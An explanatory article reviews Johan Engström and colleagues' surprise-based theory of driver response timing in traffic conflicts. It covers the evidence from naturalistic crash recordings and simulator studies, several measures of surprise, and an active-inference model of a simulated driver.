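# Johan Engström's surprise-based framework for road user response timing in traffic conflicts

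## The theory: why drivers have no fixed reaction time

Johan Engström studies driver behaviour at Waymo, Alphabet's automated-vehicle company. He and three colleagues there, Shu-Yuan Liu, Azadeh Dinparastdjadid and Camelia Simoiu, proposed a theory of when people respond to traffic conflicts, which are situations in which road users will soon collide unless one of them changes course or speed. They posted it as a preprint in August 2022 and published it in *Accident Analysis and Prevention* in 2024. They argue that drivers have no fixed reaction time in these conflicts. A driver starts to brake or swerve once enough evidence has built up that events are departing from what the driver expected, and how long this takes depends heavily on how fast the evidence arrives.

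Engström came to the subject from the vehicle industry. According to ITU's profile *ENGSTROM Johan*, he took a master's degree in evolutionary and adaptive systems at the University of Sussex in 2000, joined the truck maker Volvo Group the same year and earned a doctorate from Chalmers University in Gothenburg in 2011. By 2017 he was at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. His conference talk *What does it mean to be in the loop?* (Engstrom, 2017) already describes driving as making predictions and cancelling the errors in them.

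Makers of automated vehicles can use such a theory to compare their vehicles with human drivers. If another car cuts in front of an automated one and the two collide, whether a competent human would have avoided the crash depends largely on when that human would have begun to brake. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) also want to use the theory to set limits on how long an automated system may take to respond to its sensors, and to simulate how other people will respond to the automated vehicle. Waymo told Autonomous Vehicle International that it used the framework to establish how well an attentive, unimpaired driver avoids collisions. That driver became a reference model called NIEON, and Waymo (2026) builds its newer model on the same idea, that people drive so as to keep surprise low.

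### The traditional measure and two objections to it

Traffic engineers and accident investigators usually work with perception-response time, which is the time from a defined stimulus to the driver's response. The idea comes from laboratory psychology. In this model, the brain detects a stimulus, identifies it, decides what to do and starts the movement, and the total time is a property of the person. In 2000 Marc Green, who writes on human factors in accident reconstruction, reviewed many data sets and proposed typical values. Drivers need about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds when they know when and where a brake signal will come, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion, such as an object moving suddenly into their path. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 21 metres further in 1.5 seconds than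 in 0.75 seconds.

Green did allow that age, mental load and urgency shift the numbers somewhat. The psychologist Heikki Summala replied in the same year that urgency matters far more than this suggests, and Engström and colleagues take up the complaint. Their main evidence comes from experiments in which a participant follows another vehicle and that vehicle brakes. Engström pooled six such studies in 2010, and Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, set out the data in detail. For drivers with no second task to occupy them, the mean response time in each study condition rose with the time gap between the two vehicles at the moment the lead vehicle began to brake:

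response time (ms) = 286 + 445 × time gap (s)

The fitted line predicts a mean response time of 0.73 seconds at a gap of one second and 1.62 seconds at a gap of three seconds. It accounts for 88% of the variance in the mean response times. Green's figure of 1.25 seconds for brake lights matches the line only at a gap of about 2.2 seconds.

Response timing depends partly on what the following driver can see. As a car ahead gets closer, its image on the retina expands at a rate called looming, measured in radians per second. For a vehicle of width W at distance d, with the gap closing at speed v, looming equals W × v / (d² + W²/4). For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, looming is about 0.006 radians per second at 40 metres and about 0.09 at 10 metres, roughly sixteen times as much. A driver following at a greater distance therefore has to wait longer for strong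 visual evidence that the gap is closing, however quick that driver's reflexes are.

The delay from distraction also depends on the gap. When participants were doing a mentally demanding task, such as a phone conversation, the slope of the line roughly doubled, to 882 milliseconds per second of gap. The task adds about 0.04 seconds at a one-second gap and about 0.9 seconds at a three-second gap, according to the two equations. Adding a standard delay for distraction to a standard reaction time would be wrong at both gaps.

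The 88% describes only a small set of averages, which hide the variation among individual drivers. Several of the original papers reported speeds and distances incompletely, so Engström had to estimate some of them. In two of the studies the participants chose their own speed and following distance, so a third factor, such as age, could have affected both the gap and the response time. Both studies that compared age groups found that older drivers followed at a greater distance and braked later. Most participants also met the braking car repeatedly and had come to anticipate it. Engström and colleagues expect the gap to matter more when the braking is a real surprise, because an unprepared driver has to rely on looming. Experiments with anticipated braking cannot confirm this prediction, but they found some support for it in two data sets from another group. For gaps of 1.3 and 2.0 seconds,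 the equation predicts mean responses of 864 and 1,176 milliseconds; the reported means were 798 and 1,060.

The other objection is that on a real road it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. Even experimenters struggle with this. In a well-known study by Olson and Sivak, which Green describes in detail in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, drivers came up a hill and met a block of foam in their lane. To find out when each driver had first seen it, the experimenters had the driver travel the route again and point out the place. The end of the interval therefore came from the first run and the start came from a later one, when the driver already knew the block was there.

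Events on an ordinary road can't be rerun, and the concept of a stimulus may not apply to them. Fajen and Devaney gave an example in 2006 that became known as the tollbooth problem. A driver going 65 miles per hour sees a tollbooth about a mile ahead and knows the car will have to stop there, but sensibly carries on and brakes later. If perception-response time were measured from when the driver first saw the tollbooth, it would be most of a minute, and it wouldn't measure the driver's ability to react.

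A driver on a main road has right of way at a junction, and another car approaches on the side road. The other car should yield, but it stays at a constant speed past the point where it should have begun to slow, and pulls out. The driver on the main road can see it long before there is any danger, and no sudden event, such as a brake light coming on, marks the start of the conflict. Engström and colleagues point out that even in a driving simulator, where the experimenter could record everything to the millisecond, there would be no obvious moment at which to start timing.

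Green has since made much the same criticisms, as Engström's group acknowledges in a footnote. He now says that perception-response time depends on the situation and that "canned numbers" cannot capture it, and he complains that accident investigators still use them. He is more pessimistic than Engström's group, which thinks a better definition of the stimulus can account for much of the variation. Green thinks honest estimates for a real accident will usually span a wide range, because the moment of perception can't be observed directly and there are hardly any data for many conditions, such as driving at night.

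### Predictive processing at the wheel

The better definition draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors in those predictions. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who in the nineteenth century described perception as a kind of inference. More recently, the neuroscientist Karl Friston gave it a mathematical form and the philosopher Andy Clark gave it its current name. Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018) applied it to driving in *Great expectations*, which they presented as the first attempt to bring these concepts into applied human factors research.

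Predictive processing differs from the traditional view, in which information flows one way, from the senses, through the stages of thought, to action. It holds that the brain predicts sensory input using a learned model of how things in the world cause sensations, and that the senses mainly check these predictions. When prediction and input differ, the brain can revise the prediction, which corresponds to perception, or the body can change the input until it fits the prediction, which corresponds to action. For example, a driver following another car on an otherwise empty motorway predicts no looming. If the car ahead slows, looming appears and the prediction is wrong. The driver can accept that the gap is closing, brake until the looming stops and the original prediction holds again, or do both.

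Drivers make predictions at several levels. Low-level predictions concern things like looming in the next instant, and higher-level ones concern how the situation will develop. The higher-level predictions shape the lower-level ones. For example, a driver who believes that the truck ahead is about to leave the road will predict strong looming for a few seconds and then none. The brain also gives more weight to errors in predictions it is confident about.

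All of this depends on a driver's past experience, and *Great expectations* gives an example of how that experience can mislead. When two-way bicycle lanes spread in Sweden and Finland in the 1990s, drivers turning right began to hit cyclists coming from the right. Summala and a colleague observed drivers at such places and concluded they looked mostly to the left, where traffic had always come from. Engström and colleagues interpret this as a confident prediction, built up over years, that was no longer accurate. The cyclists, who had right of way, assumed the drivers had seen them.

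For emergency braking, the theory implies that drivers respond to unexpected looming rather than to looming as such. In the most familiar case, the driver expects no looming, so the unexpected looming equals the total looming, and models based on either give the same answer. The seven authors concede that here their perspective "does not really bring anything new to the table" about when braking begins. Their theory's predictions differ from those of a plain looming theory only when the driver already expected some looming.

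The response-timing paper keeps the central idea of this earlier work, that people respond to a mismatch between expectation and observation. It leaves out the account of how the body carries out a movement, and it does not predict how hard a driver will brake or which way the driver will steer. Earlier models of prediction error in driving dealt with looming, and so with rear-end conflicts. Engström and colleagues replace looming error with surprise, the degree to which an observation departs from what the prior belief predicted. The prior belief is whatever the road user expects to happen next, expressed as probabilities, and it need not be conscious. It can concern anything, such as whether a car will yield or whether a vehicle in the next lane will stay there. In principle, the same account then covers any conflict for which someone can say what the road user expected and what would have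 contradicted it.

Using the framework does not require accepting all of the theory behind it. Engström and his coauthors use terms from Bayesian statistics but say that a working model need not perform Bayesian calculations. A reader could also doubt that the whole brain runs on prediction error and still accept that drivers respond when their expectations are violated.

### One braking car, two beliefs

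When two cars approach a red light, the driver behind believes that the car in front will slow down, and so predicts brake lights and some looming. When both appear, they fit this prior belief, so the belief after the observation (the posterior belief) is the same as before. The driver behind also slows down, but as part of a plan that the red light had already prompted. Some drivers wait for the brake lights in front before braking, but even then the lights are a cue they expected, and their belief about the situation does not change.

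If the same cars are on an open motorway with nothing visible ahead of them, the driver's prior belief gives a high probability to the car in front carrying on and a very low probability to it braking. The driver therefore expects almost no looming. When the car in front brakes, its brake lights and growing image are surprising because they are improbable under that belief. As more surprising evidence comes in, the probability that the car is braking rises, and when it reaches a threshold, the driver brakes or swerves.

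In an invented example, a driver starts with a 2% belief that the car ahead will brake, and each glimpse of looming is five times as likely if the car is braking as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to 9% after one glimpse, then to 34%, 72% and 93%. If the driver acts at 90%, they respond after the fourth glimpse. If the car brakes harder, each glimpse might be twenty-five times as likely, and the same driver would respond after two glimpses, in half the time.

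Psychologists call this kind of model an evidence accumulation model, in which a signal builds up over time and triggers a response when it reaches a threshold. Gustav Markkula and others had already used such models for braking, usually with looming as the signal, whereas the surprise-based version uses surprise. The model explains why response times depend on the situation, since belief reaches the threshold sooner when evidence comes in quickly. Tiredness, mental load or fog can still be represented as a slower build-up of belief.

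The threshold is a compromise between speed and accuracy. If the driver in the invented example acted at 70% certainty, they would brake one glimpse earlier, but they would also brake hard for cars that had only briefly touched their brakes. If they waited until they were nearly certain, they would rarely overreact but would sometimes hit the car in front.

Green describes behaviour that fits this scheme less well. A driver who meets a lorry blocking the whole road, with oncoming traffic to the left and a ditch to the right, may understand what is happening and still hesitate for a long time or never respond. Drivers at high speed often press the brake part of the way and wait to see whether that is enough, apparently for fear of losing control. In these cases the delay comes from choosing between bad options after recognising the danger. A modeller could imitate it with a higher threshold,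 but the framework has no rule for how much higher. Engström's group acknowledges the problem with partial braking. The models in their paper represent a single change of belief followed by a single emergency manoeuvre, and a more gradual response would need a more elaborate model.

A surprised driver needs to act immediately only when a collision is close. If the braking car is far ahead, the driver can revise their belief about it and slow down later. Engström and colleagues therefore define response time only for traffic conflicts. An experimenter can instruct a participant to press the pedal at the first sight of a brake light, but nobody gives such instructions on the road. When a driver has no need to act at once, as when approaching a tollbooth, the delay before they act is not a meaningful response time.

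Within a conflict, response time is measured from the first surprising observation, which the authors call the stimulus onset. At the junction, the driver on the main road expects the other car to slow and yield. The other car's steady approach is unsurprising until it is too close to stop comfortably. From then on, its constant speed is itself the surprising evidence. The authors remark that one could drop the notion of response time and simply model when the manoeuvre begins. They keep it because it is useful in practice, for instance when they fit a simple model to recorded crashes and near-crashes.

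Applying this definition depends on getting the prior belief right. Engström's group expects French and American drivers to differ in the same situation because they are used to different traffic. There is also a risk of circularity, since an analyst could explain any late response by supposing that the driver expected something else, and then no response could count against the theory. To prevent this, the analyst fixes the prior belief in advance for each type of situation as the normal course of events, such as the other car yielding or the car in front driving on. This makes the theory testable but ignores what any particular driver expected.

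### The car that stops halfway through its turn

The choice between looming and surprise matters when a lead car slows to turn off the road. The driver behind has seen this hundreds of times and expects the car to be gone in a moment, so he or she doesn't brake and deliberately lets the gap close and the looming grow strong. Then the turning car stops halfway through the turn because something is blocking its way.

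Drivers who deliberately close in on a turning car do not brake early, while it is still turning as expected, as they would if looming itself built up to a response. According to Engström and colleagues, the surprising evidence begins when the car stops and the looming exceeds what a completed turn would have produced. An investigator who started timing at the brake lights, or at the first strong looming, would measure a very long response time and might well attribute it to distraction, even though the driver was watching the road and responded promptly to the surprising evidence.

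The example is based on a real near-crash, recorded on video and described by Engström and colleagues, in which a driver closed on a truck that was leaving the road, and then another vehicle blocked the truck's exit. They also cite an earlier analysis of thirty heavy-vehicle crashes. In three of these, drivers kept up their speed on a motorway on-ramp behind a stopped vehicle, presumably expecting to merge before they reached it, but then found no gap in the traffic. The researchers inferred these expectations from what the drivers did. They called for a study of a larger set of recorded crashes to find out how common the mechanism is.

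## Evidence from recorded crashes and near-crashes

Engström and colleagues tested the theory on recordings from SHRP2, a US study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and sensors for up to a year. The volunteers covered about 40 million miles and had about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. These events happened in everyday driving, so they are the kind of conflict the theory is meant to explain.

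Each car recorded video of the road ahead and its own speed and acceleration, but not the precise positions of other vehicles. A computer model that predicts what other road users will do needs those positions, so the researchers identified the surprising evidence by hand.

### How annotators mark a conflict

For each type of conflict, the researchers write down two hypotheses. The initial hypothesis is the driver's prior belief, for example that the car in front will drive on. The alternative hypothesis is that a conflict is developing, for example because the car in front is braking. An annotator then marks three moments in the recording:

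- T1, the stimulus onset, is the first visible evidence against the initial hypothesis.
- T2, the stimulus end, is the point at which the alternative hypothesis has become certain.
- The manoeuvre start is when the driver begins to brake or swerve in response.

Ramp-up time is T2 minus T1, and response time is the manoeuvre start minus T1. A short ramp-up time means the surprising evidence arrived quickly.

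When a lead car brakes, T1 is the moment of its first surprising brake light or first visible surprising deceleration, whichever comes sooner. A brake light is surprising on a road with no traffic visible ahead, or when the lead car has just passed a green light and is in the middle of the junction. It is unsurprising in dense traffic, on the approach to a junction, on a downhill stretch that calls for braking, or if the same light went on and off a few seconds earlier. Deceleration is surprising if the lead car had no apparent reason to slow down, or if it decelerates at more than 3 metres per second squared, which is harder than normal braking. At long distances, annotators treat the deceleration as invisible until looming exceeds 0.005 radians per second.

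T2 is the moment when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. For a car 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, looming reaches 0.005 radians per second at a distance of about 60 metres and 0.05 at about 19 metres. The researchers measured looming with software that tracked the lead vehicle's left and right corners through the video. From the vehicle's width in each frame and the camera's focal length, they calculated its visual angle and how fast that angle was growing.

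A driver who brakes before T2 slows the looming and so delays T2. Drivers did this in five events in the final sample. For these events, the researchers extended the looming curve from before the braking to estimate when it would have reached the threshold if the driver had not braked.

SHRP2 has no reliable record of pedal or steering movements, so annotators used the car's acceleration data to mark the start of the manoeuvre as the point where deceleration began to increase. Response time therefore includes the time the driver took to move a foot to the brake and any delay in the brakes.

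The same method can describe other conflicts. If a car cuts in from the next lane, the initial hypothesis is that it will stay in its lane. On a straight road, T1 is when it starts to move sideways and T2 is when it starts to cross the lane boundary. If a car on a side road is supposed to yield, T1 can be when it comes within a metre of the main road lane without slowing, or when it would have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to stop in time. T2 is when it crosses into the lane. Engström and colleagues say that about thirty such rule sets cover most of the real events they have encountered.

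Hindsight could bias the annotations. Annotators know that every recording ends in a crash or near-crash, so they may notice early signs that a driver could reasonably have ignored. The written rules reduce this risk because they refer to features anyone can check in the video, such as a queue ahead. Two people also annotated each event. They discussed differences of 300 milliseconds or more, and the first annotator settled smaller ones. Engström and colleagues accept that some subjectivity remains and that the chosen features may not match what the driver reacted to. They would like to replace the annotators with an automated measure of surprise. In the meantime, researchers could test for hindsight bias by showing annotators clips that stop before the outcome, mixed with clips of uneventful driving.

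The threshold for T2, 0.05, is another weak point. The researchers call it "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it partly because it improved their model's fit and partly because looming never reached the threshold in some events. The model therefore probably fits the SHRP2 data somewhat better than it would fit new recordings.

### Which conflicts were left

SHRP2 contained 119 crashes and 3,669 near-crashes in which the volunteer's car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. The researchers drew events at random until they had four crashes and 100 near-crashes that met their criteria. To qualify, the driver had to brake harder than usual at T1 or shortly after it, T1 had to be visible to the camera, the video had to be good enough to analyse, and the lead vehicle had to stay mostly in the lane.

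Annotation was slow, so they examined only 60 of these 104 events, including all four crashes. They then excluded 24:

| Reason for exclusion | Events |
|---|---|
| Driver looked away from the road ahead or closed their eyes | 14 |
| Driver did not respond | 5 |
| Software could not track the lead vehicle | 3 |
| Driver was drowsy | 1 |
| Selection error | 1 |

In 25 of the remaining 36 events, the lead vehicle braked unexpectedly. In seven, the driver came up behind a stopped or slow vehicle, and in four the lead vehicle was leaving the lane when it braked.

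The researchers excluded distracted and drowsy drivers to get a benchmark for attentive, unimpaired ones. But a driver can look at the road while daydreaming or talking on the phone, and drunkenness may not be apparent on video. Engström and colleagues acknowledge that some such drivers may remain in the sample. If so, the fitted responses are probably slower than those of fully attentive drivers. The amount of slowing may vary with the situation, as the delay from a demanding mental task did in the earlier braking experiments.

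### The fitted line

The researchers fitted a straight line to the 36 events:

response time (s) = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (s)

If a lead car brakes hard at close range and the evidence builds up over 0.5 seconds (the ramp-up time), the predicted response time is 0.87 seconds. With a ramp-up time of 2 seconds, the prediction is 1.57 seconds. Green's standard figure of 1.25 seconds for brake lights matches the prediction only at a ramp-up time of about 1.3 seconds, so it is too long for faster conflicts and too short for slower ones.

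At ramp-up times above about 1.2 seconds, the line predicts that the driver will respond before T2. This fits the theory, in which drivers can act before they are certain. T2 is used to measure how quickly the evidence arrives and does not trigger the response.

The correlation between ramp-up time and response time is 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for about 30% of the variance in response time between events. The fitted line therefore predicts individual drivers' response times poorly, especially in slow conflicts, where response times vary most. Engström and colleagues attribute part of the remaining variation to their simple annotation rules. The model also leaves out age, driving experience, tiredness and poor visibility, though they point out that someone using it to predict responses may not know them.

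Part of the correlation could come from the method. Both times start at T1, so an annotator who marks T1 too early lengthens both, and one who marks it too late shortens both. Such errors would produce some correlation even if drivers' response times did not depend on how fast the evidence arrived.

The selection of events could have a similar effect. A driver who responds early to a slowly developing conflict can brake gently, so the event may never count as a near-crash. A driver who responds late to a quickly developing conflict will crash, and the sample contains very few crashes. The database would then contain slower responses to slower conflicts, regardless of what determined the timing. Engström and colleagues say that their rule about hard braking near T1 protects against selection bias "at least partly".

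Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) had already dealt with this problem in a larger study, *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, which analysed 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes from SHRP2 and a second collection that included trucks and buses. They measured urgency by dividing the looming of the lead vehicle by its visual angle, which gives roughly one divided by the time to collision. A value of 0.2 per second means a collision is about five seconds away.

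In 122 events, the driver was already watching the road when urgency reached 0.2. Eighty of these drivers began to brake within the next second, 20 had already started and 22 took longer. In another 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after urgency had passed that level, and all but one began to brake within a second. They took 0.42 seconds on average.

Markkula and colleagues accept that selection may have distorted these distributions somewhat. They argue it could explain why few drivers braked before urgency reached 0.2, since early braking would have kept many events out of the database. Selection explains less well why most of the others braked so soon afterwards.

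Their data also show why the onset of brake lights is a poor starting point for timing a driver's response. In 59% of the events they analysed for brake timing, the lead vehicle's brake lights were on throughout, and in another 7% they never came on. When the lights came on while the driver was looking, the driver usually began to brake more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

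### Four simulator studies

Driving simulators avoid both problems because the experimenter knows exactly when the brake lights come on, and every participant meets the conflict, however early or late they respond. Engström and colleagues therefore used their line to predict the average response times in four earlier simulator studies (Engström et al., 2010; Ljung Aust et al., 2013; Markkula, 2014; Nilsson et al., 2018). In each study, a faster vehicle overtook the participant and then braked for no apparent reason. The researchers used only each participant's first encounter, when the braking was still a surprise.

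| Study | Drivers | Initial time gap (s) | Ramp-up time (s) | Observed mean response (s) | Predicted mean response (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engström, 2010 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
| Ljung Aust, 2013 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |
| Markkula, 2014 | 48 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| Nilsson, 2018 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.94 |

The model explains 62% of the variance in the four averages, according to the reported R² of 0.62. The rounded figures in the table give an R² of about 0.66. The model's predictions are off by 0.35 seconds on average, compared with 0.9 seconds for a fixed response time of 1.25 seconds. This fixed time is less accurate than using the overall mean for every study.

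This is good evidence against a single reaction time, but four averages can't establish much about the exact line. Three of the four ramp-up times lie outside the range the researchers used to fit the line, which ended at 2.2 seconds. Engström and colleagues see this as a sign that the model generalises. However, the model's largest error, 0.8 seconds, is at the longest ramp-up time, and its predictions for the 2010 and 2014 studies are in the wrong order. The test is also not very independent, because Engström co-authored three of the four studies and all four used the same basic scenario.

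The largest error may have arisen because Engström and colleagues placed T1 too early. They define T1 as the first evidence available to the driver, but they put it at the moment the lead car's brake lights came on. According to Markkula and colleagues, the drivers in the 2013 study were looking at a display inside the vehicle when the lead car began to brake, and they looked back at the road 1.49 seconds later on average. Moving T1 to the average time of this glance back reduces the observed response time to about 1.67 seconds and the ramp-up time to about 2.1 seconds. The line then predicts a response time of 1.62 seconds. This is only a rough calculation from the averages of eight drivers.

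For the 2018 study, Engström and colleagues give the lead car's speed when it began to brake as 48 kilometres per hour, while Markkula and colleagues give it as 80. At the higher speed, looming from a car 1.8 metres wide would take about 1.8 seconds to reach the threshold, and the line would predict a response time of about 1.5 seconds, well above the observed 1.04 seconds.

### Surprise compared with plain looming

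Markkula and colleagues had already made predictions for the same four studies without using surprise. For each recorded conflict, they measured the time from when urgency reached 0.2 to when a collision would have occurred if the driver had done nothing, and calculated how far through this interval the driver began to brake. They applied the resulting distribution to simulations of the four experiments and explained 73% of the variance in the average response times. Their averages differ from those in the table by at most 0.07 seconds.

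The difference between 73% and 62% is weak evidence with only four data points, but it gives no reason to prefer the surprise model for ordinary rear-end conflicts. The two models are also similar in these conflicts, because looming determines T2 and the driver's expectations affect the surprise model mainly through the choice of T1.

The two accounts differ when a driver expects strong looming, but only four of the 36 SHRP2 events were of this type, and none of the simulator studies tested it. Markkula and colleagues noticed that the latest responses in their data often came in such situations, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. In one example, a slower vehicle signalled that it was leaving the motorway, then stayed in the lane and stopped.

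Later work on rear-end conflicts also treats looming as central. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a simulated driver cannot detect looming below a certain threshold. Without this limit, the simulated driver braked sooner than people did at long following distances. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) summarises the evidence from real driving as favouring looming thresholds and evidence accumulation over fixed reaction times.

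The main argument for surprise is therefore that it can cover more kinds of conflict. A driver may need to respond to a car drifting into the lane, or failing to yield at a junction, before looming gives a clear warning. The surprise model has rules for both situations, but Engström and colleagues fitted it only to rear-end conflicts. They say extending it is straightforward in principle and leave validation to future work. That work would have to recheck the values 0.63 and 0.47 for each type of conflict, because T2 marks a different event in each. One second between a car's first sideways movement and its crossing of the lane boundary may not give a driver the same evidence as one second between a brake light and strong looming.

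## Computer models of surprise and driving-simulator experiments

The annotation method requires people to judge what the driver in each conflict expected and when the evidence began to contradict that expectation. Engström and colleagues also sketched how software could do much of this work. A program predicts where the other vehicle will be, and this prediction stands in for the driver's prior belief.

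For the predictions they used MultiPath, a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of driving data. For each moment in the next few seconds, it gives probabilities for the positions that another vehicle may have reached. In a simulated cut-in, the researchers took the prediction from one second earlier and looked up how probable it had made the other car's present lateral position. The negative logarithm of that probability is the surprisal, which is low for likely positions and high for unlikely ones. It feeds into an evidence accumulation equation:

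dA/dt = k·s(t) + λA(t) + v(t)

- A(t) is the activation, the evidence that has built up by time t, and dA/dt is how fast it is changing.
- s(t) is the surprisal at time t.
- k is the gain, which sets how strongly surprisal raises the activation.
- λ is the leakage. It has to be negative for old evidence to fade.
- v(t) is random noise, which makes response times vary.

The driver starts to brake or swerve when A reaches 1. In an invented example with k at 0.5 and no noise or leakage, a steady surprisal of 4 triggers a response after 0.5 seconds, and a steady 1 does so after 2 seconds. With leakage added (λ = −0.6), the stronger signal takes about 0.6 seconds, and the weaker one never triggers a response because the activation levels off at 0.83. Leakage therefore lets a driver ignore mildly odd behaviour however long it lasts.

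In the cut-in simulation, surprisal stayed near zero until the other car began to move over, then rose and pushed the activation towards the threshold. This did not validate the computer model, because the researchers had fitted its gain, leakage and noise to response onsets from their annotation-based model. Even a perfect match would mainly have shown that the software can reproduce the annotation method's results. The researchers presented the simulation as an example and left further work on such models to later papers.

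### Measuring surprise

Surprisal can be negative when the predicted quantity is continuous, which is a problem in this equation. Suppose the software predicts a car's lateral position with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose standard deviation is 0.3 metres. The distribution gives a probability density per metre, which can be greater than 1. At the predicted position the density is 1.33, so the surprisal, its negative logarithm, is below zero.

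| Distance from predicted position | Density per metre | Surprisal, working in metres | Surprisal, working in centimetres | Residual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.33 | −0.29 | 4.32 | 0 |
| 0.9 m | 0.015 | 4.21 | 8.82 | 4.50 |

A car that does exactly what the driver expects would lower the activation if the modeller works in metres and raise it if the modeller works in centimetres. The effect also depends on how certain the software's prediction is. With a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, surprisal at the predicted position is +0.41 even when position is measured in metres, so evidence of a conflict would build up while nothing unusual was happening.

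In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström criticise surprisal on related grounds. When they divide the road into small bins to turn densities into probabilities, the most likely outcome still has a surprisal above zero, and the value depends on bin size. In their example, surprisal at the predicted position is about 2.0 with 10-centimetre bins and 4.3 with 1-centimetre bins. They also cite an experiment in which people reported no surprise when the most expected outcome occurred.

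They propose residual information instead, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest density in the prediction to the density of what happened. It is zero when the most likely outcome occurs and positive otherwise, and the units cancel out. For a single Gaussian, it equals the squared distance from the predicted position divided by twice the squared standard deviation. The car 0.9 metres from its predicted position scores 4.5 if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres but only about 1.1 if it is 0.6, since the same departure is less surprising to a driver who was less sure.

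Surprisal and residual information compare a prediction with what happened, whereas Bayesian surprise compares two predictions about the same future moment, one made before new evidence arrives and one made after. Bayesian surprise can register hard braking early, because the car's predicted position a few seconds later changes while its current position is still little affected. Its drawback is that it is seldom zero, even when everything goes as expected, because new evidence usually makes a prediction more precise.

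The researchers' other proposal, antithesis, counts only outcomes that used to look unlikely and have become more likely. For example, a car on a motorway with its turn signal on may be about to change lanes, or its driver may have forgotten the signal. Evidence for either outcome changes the prediction, which produces Bayesian surprise, but antithesis should stay at zero because neither had looked unlikely.

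Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried all four measures on two events recorded by Waymo vehicles, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as the researchers intended. Two hand-picked events can't establish which measure best matches human surprise, and the researchers did not compare the signals with drivers' response times. They also point out that surprise alone is not a reason to act, since a car that stops on a parallel road may be very surprising without affecting what the driver should do.

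*Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics* (Mao, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University, is a small test from outside Waymo, although its examiner, Jonas Bärgman, had co-written *Great expectations* with Engström. Mao used the measures to find risky cut-ins in drone recordings of motorway traffic and compared them with time headway, the time gap between the car that cuts in and the car behind it. Mao used a simple model in which every vehicle keeps its current velocity, rather than a trained model like MultiPath.

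Mao scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if every risky cut-in ranks above every harmless one. Time headway scored 0.982, antithesis 0.949, Bayesian surprise 0.912 and residual information 0.781. Headway and surprise together flagged 1,225 events. Both flagged 941 of these, and surprise alone flagged only nine. However, the comparison favours headway because Mao labelled cut-ins as risky by hand using a boundary of 3 seconds of headway. Mao also tested only whether surprise can detect risky events, not whether it predicts when drivers respond to them.

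### A simulated driver that chooses what to do

The accumulation equation gives the timing of a response but not which response the driver makes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues built a simulated driver that also brakes and steers, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). The model draws on active inference, an extension of predictive processing to action in which agents choose the actions they expect to keep surprise low. The simulated driver repeats the same steps every 0.2 seconds.

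The model first estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size of the vehicle's image and the rate at which it expands, called looming. The estimates become less certain with distance, and the model cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, looming falls below this threshold beyond about 63 metres.

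Next the simulated driver predicts what the other vehicle will do. It keeps 75 estimates of the vehicle's position and motion and projects each one six seconds ahead, with random changes in steering and acceleration. It gives more weight to futures in which the vehicle follows traffic norms, such as staying in its lane or yielding. Without this weighting, it would take evasive action against cars that were merely driving in the next lane. Once the other vehicle has broken a norm, the simulated driver no longer uses that norm to rule out dangerous futures.

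It then checks its current plan against these predictions. Surprise is the gap between the best outcome it could hope for and the outcome it expects if it sticks to the plan:

new evidence total = old evidence total + gain × surprise

While the total is below 1, the model keeps its plan and extends it by one step. When the total reaches 1, the model makes a new plan. This rule has no leakage or noise.

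"Surprise" means something different here than in the 2022 framework. It measures how bad the current plan has become, whereas surprisal measures how improbable the other car's position was. This solves the problem of the car on the parallel road, because that car has no effect on the plan. But the new measure also mixes expectations with preferences, so the simulated driver's surprise increases even when it just has to drive more slowly than it would like. The drivers' expectations enter the model mainly through the traffic norms.

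To make a new plan, the simulated driver generates 100 candidate sequences of braking, accelerating and steering, keeps the best ten, generates 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. It picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is low when a plan leads to outcomes the driver prefers (pragmatic value) or yields useful information (epistemic value). The driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, use the controls gently, keep a safe distance and avoid a collision. The penalty is 15,000 for leaving the road, 10,000 for a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and 1,000 for driving on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane. Moving a foot between pedals adds 0.2 seconds.

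Schumann and colleagues set 13 of the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two types of conflict, and took most of the others from earlier work. They then used all the same values for a third type. The results are most sensitive to the gain and the collision penalty.

### Braking cars and oncoming cars

The researchers first simulated a lead car that brakes hard, and ran each of 28 combinations of speed and time gap 32 times. In one run at 15 metres per second with a 1.5-second gap, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot, so it responded after 1.4 seconds. Response times were typically about 1 second at gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and rose at longer gaps, much as in the pooled braking experiments. The simulated driver also braked harder in more urgent conflicts, as people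 do.

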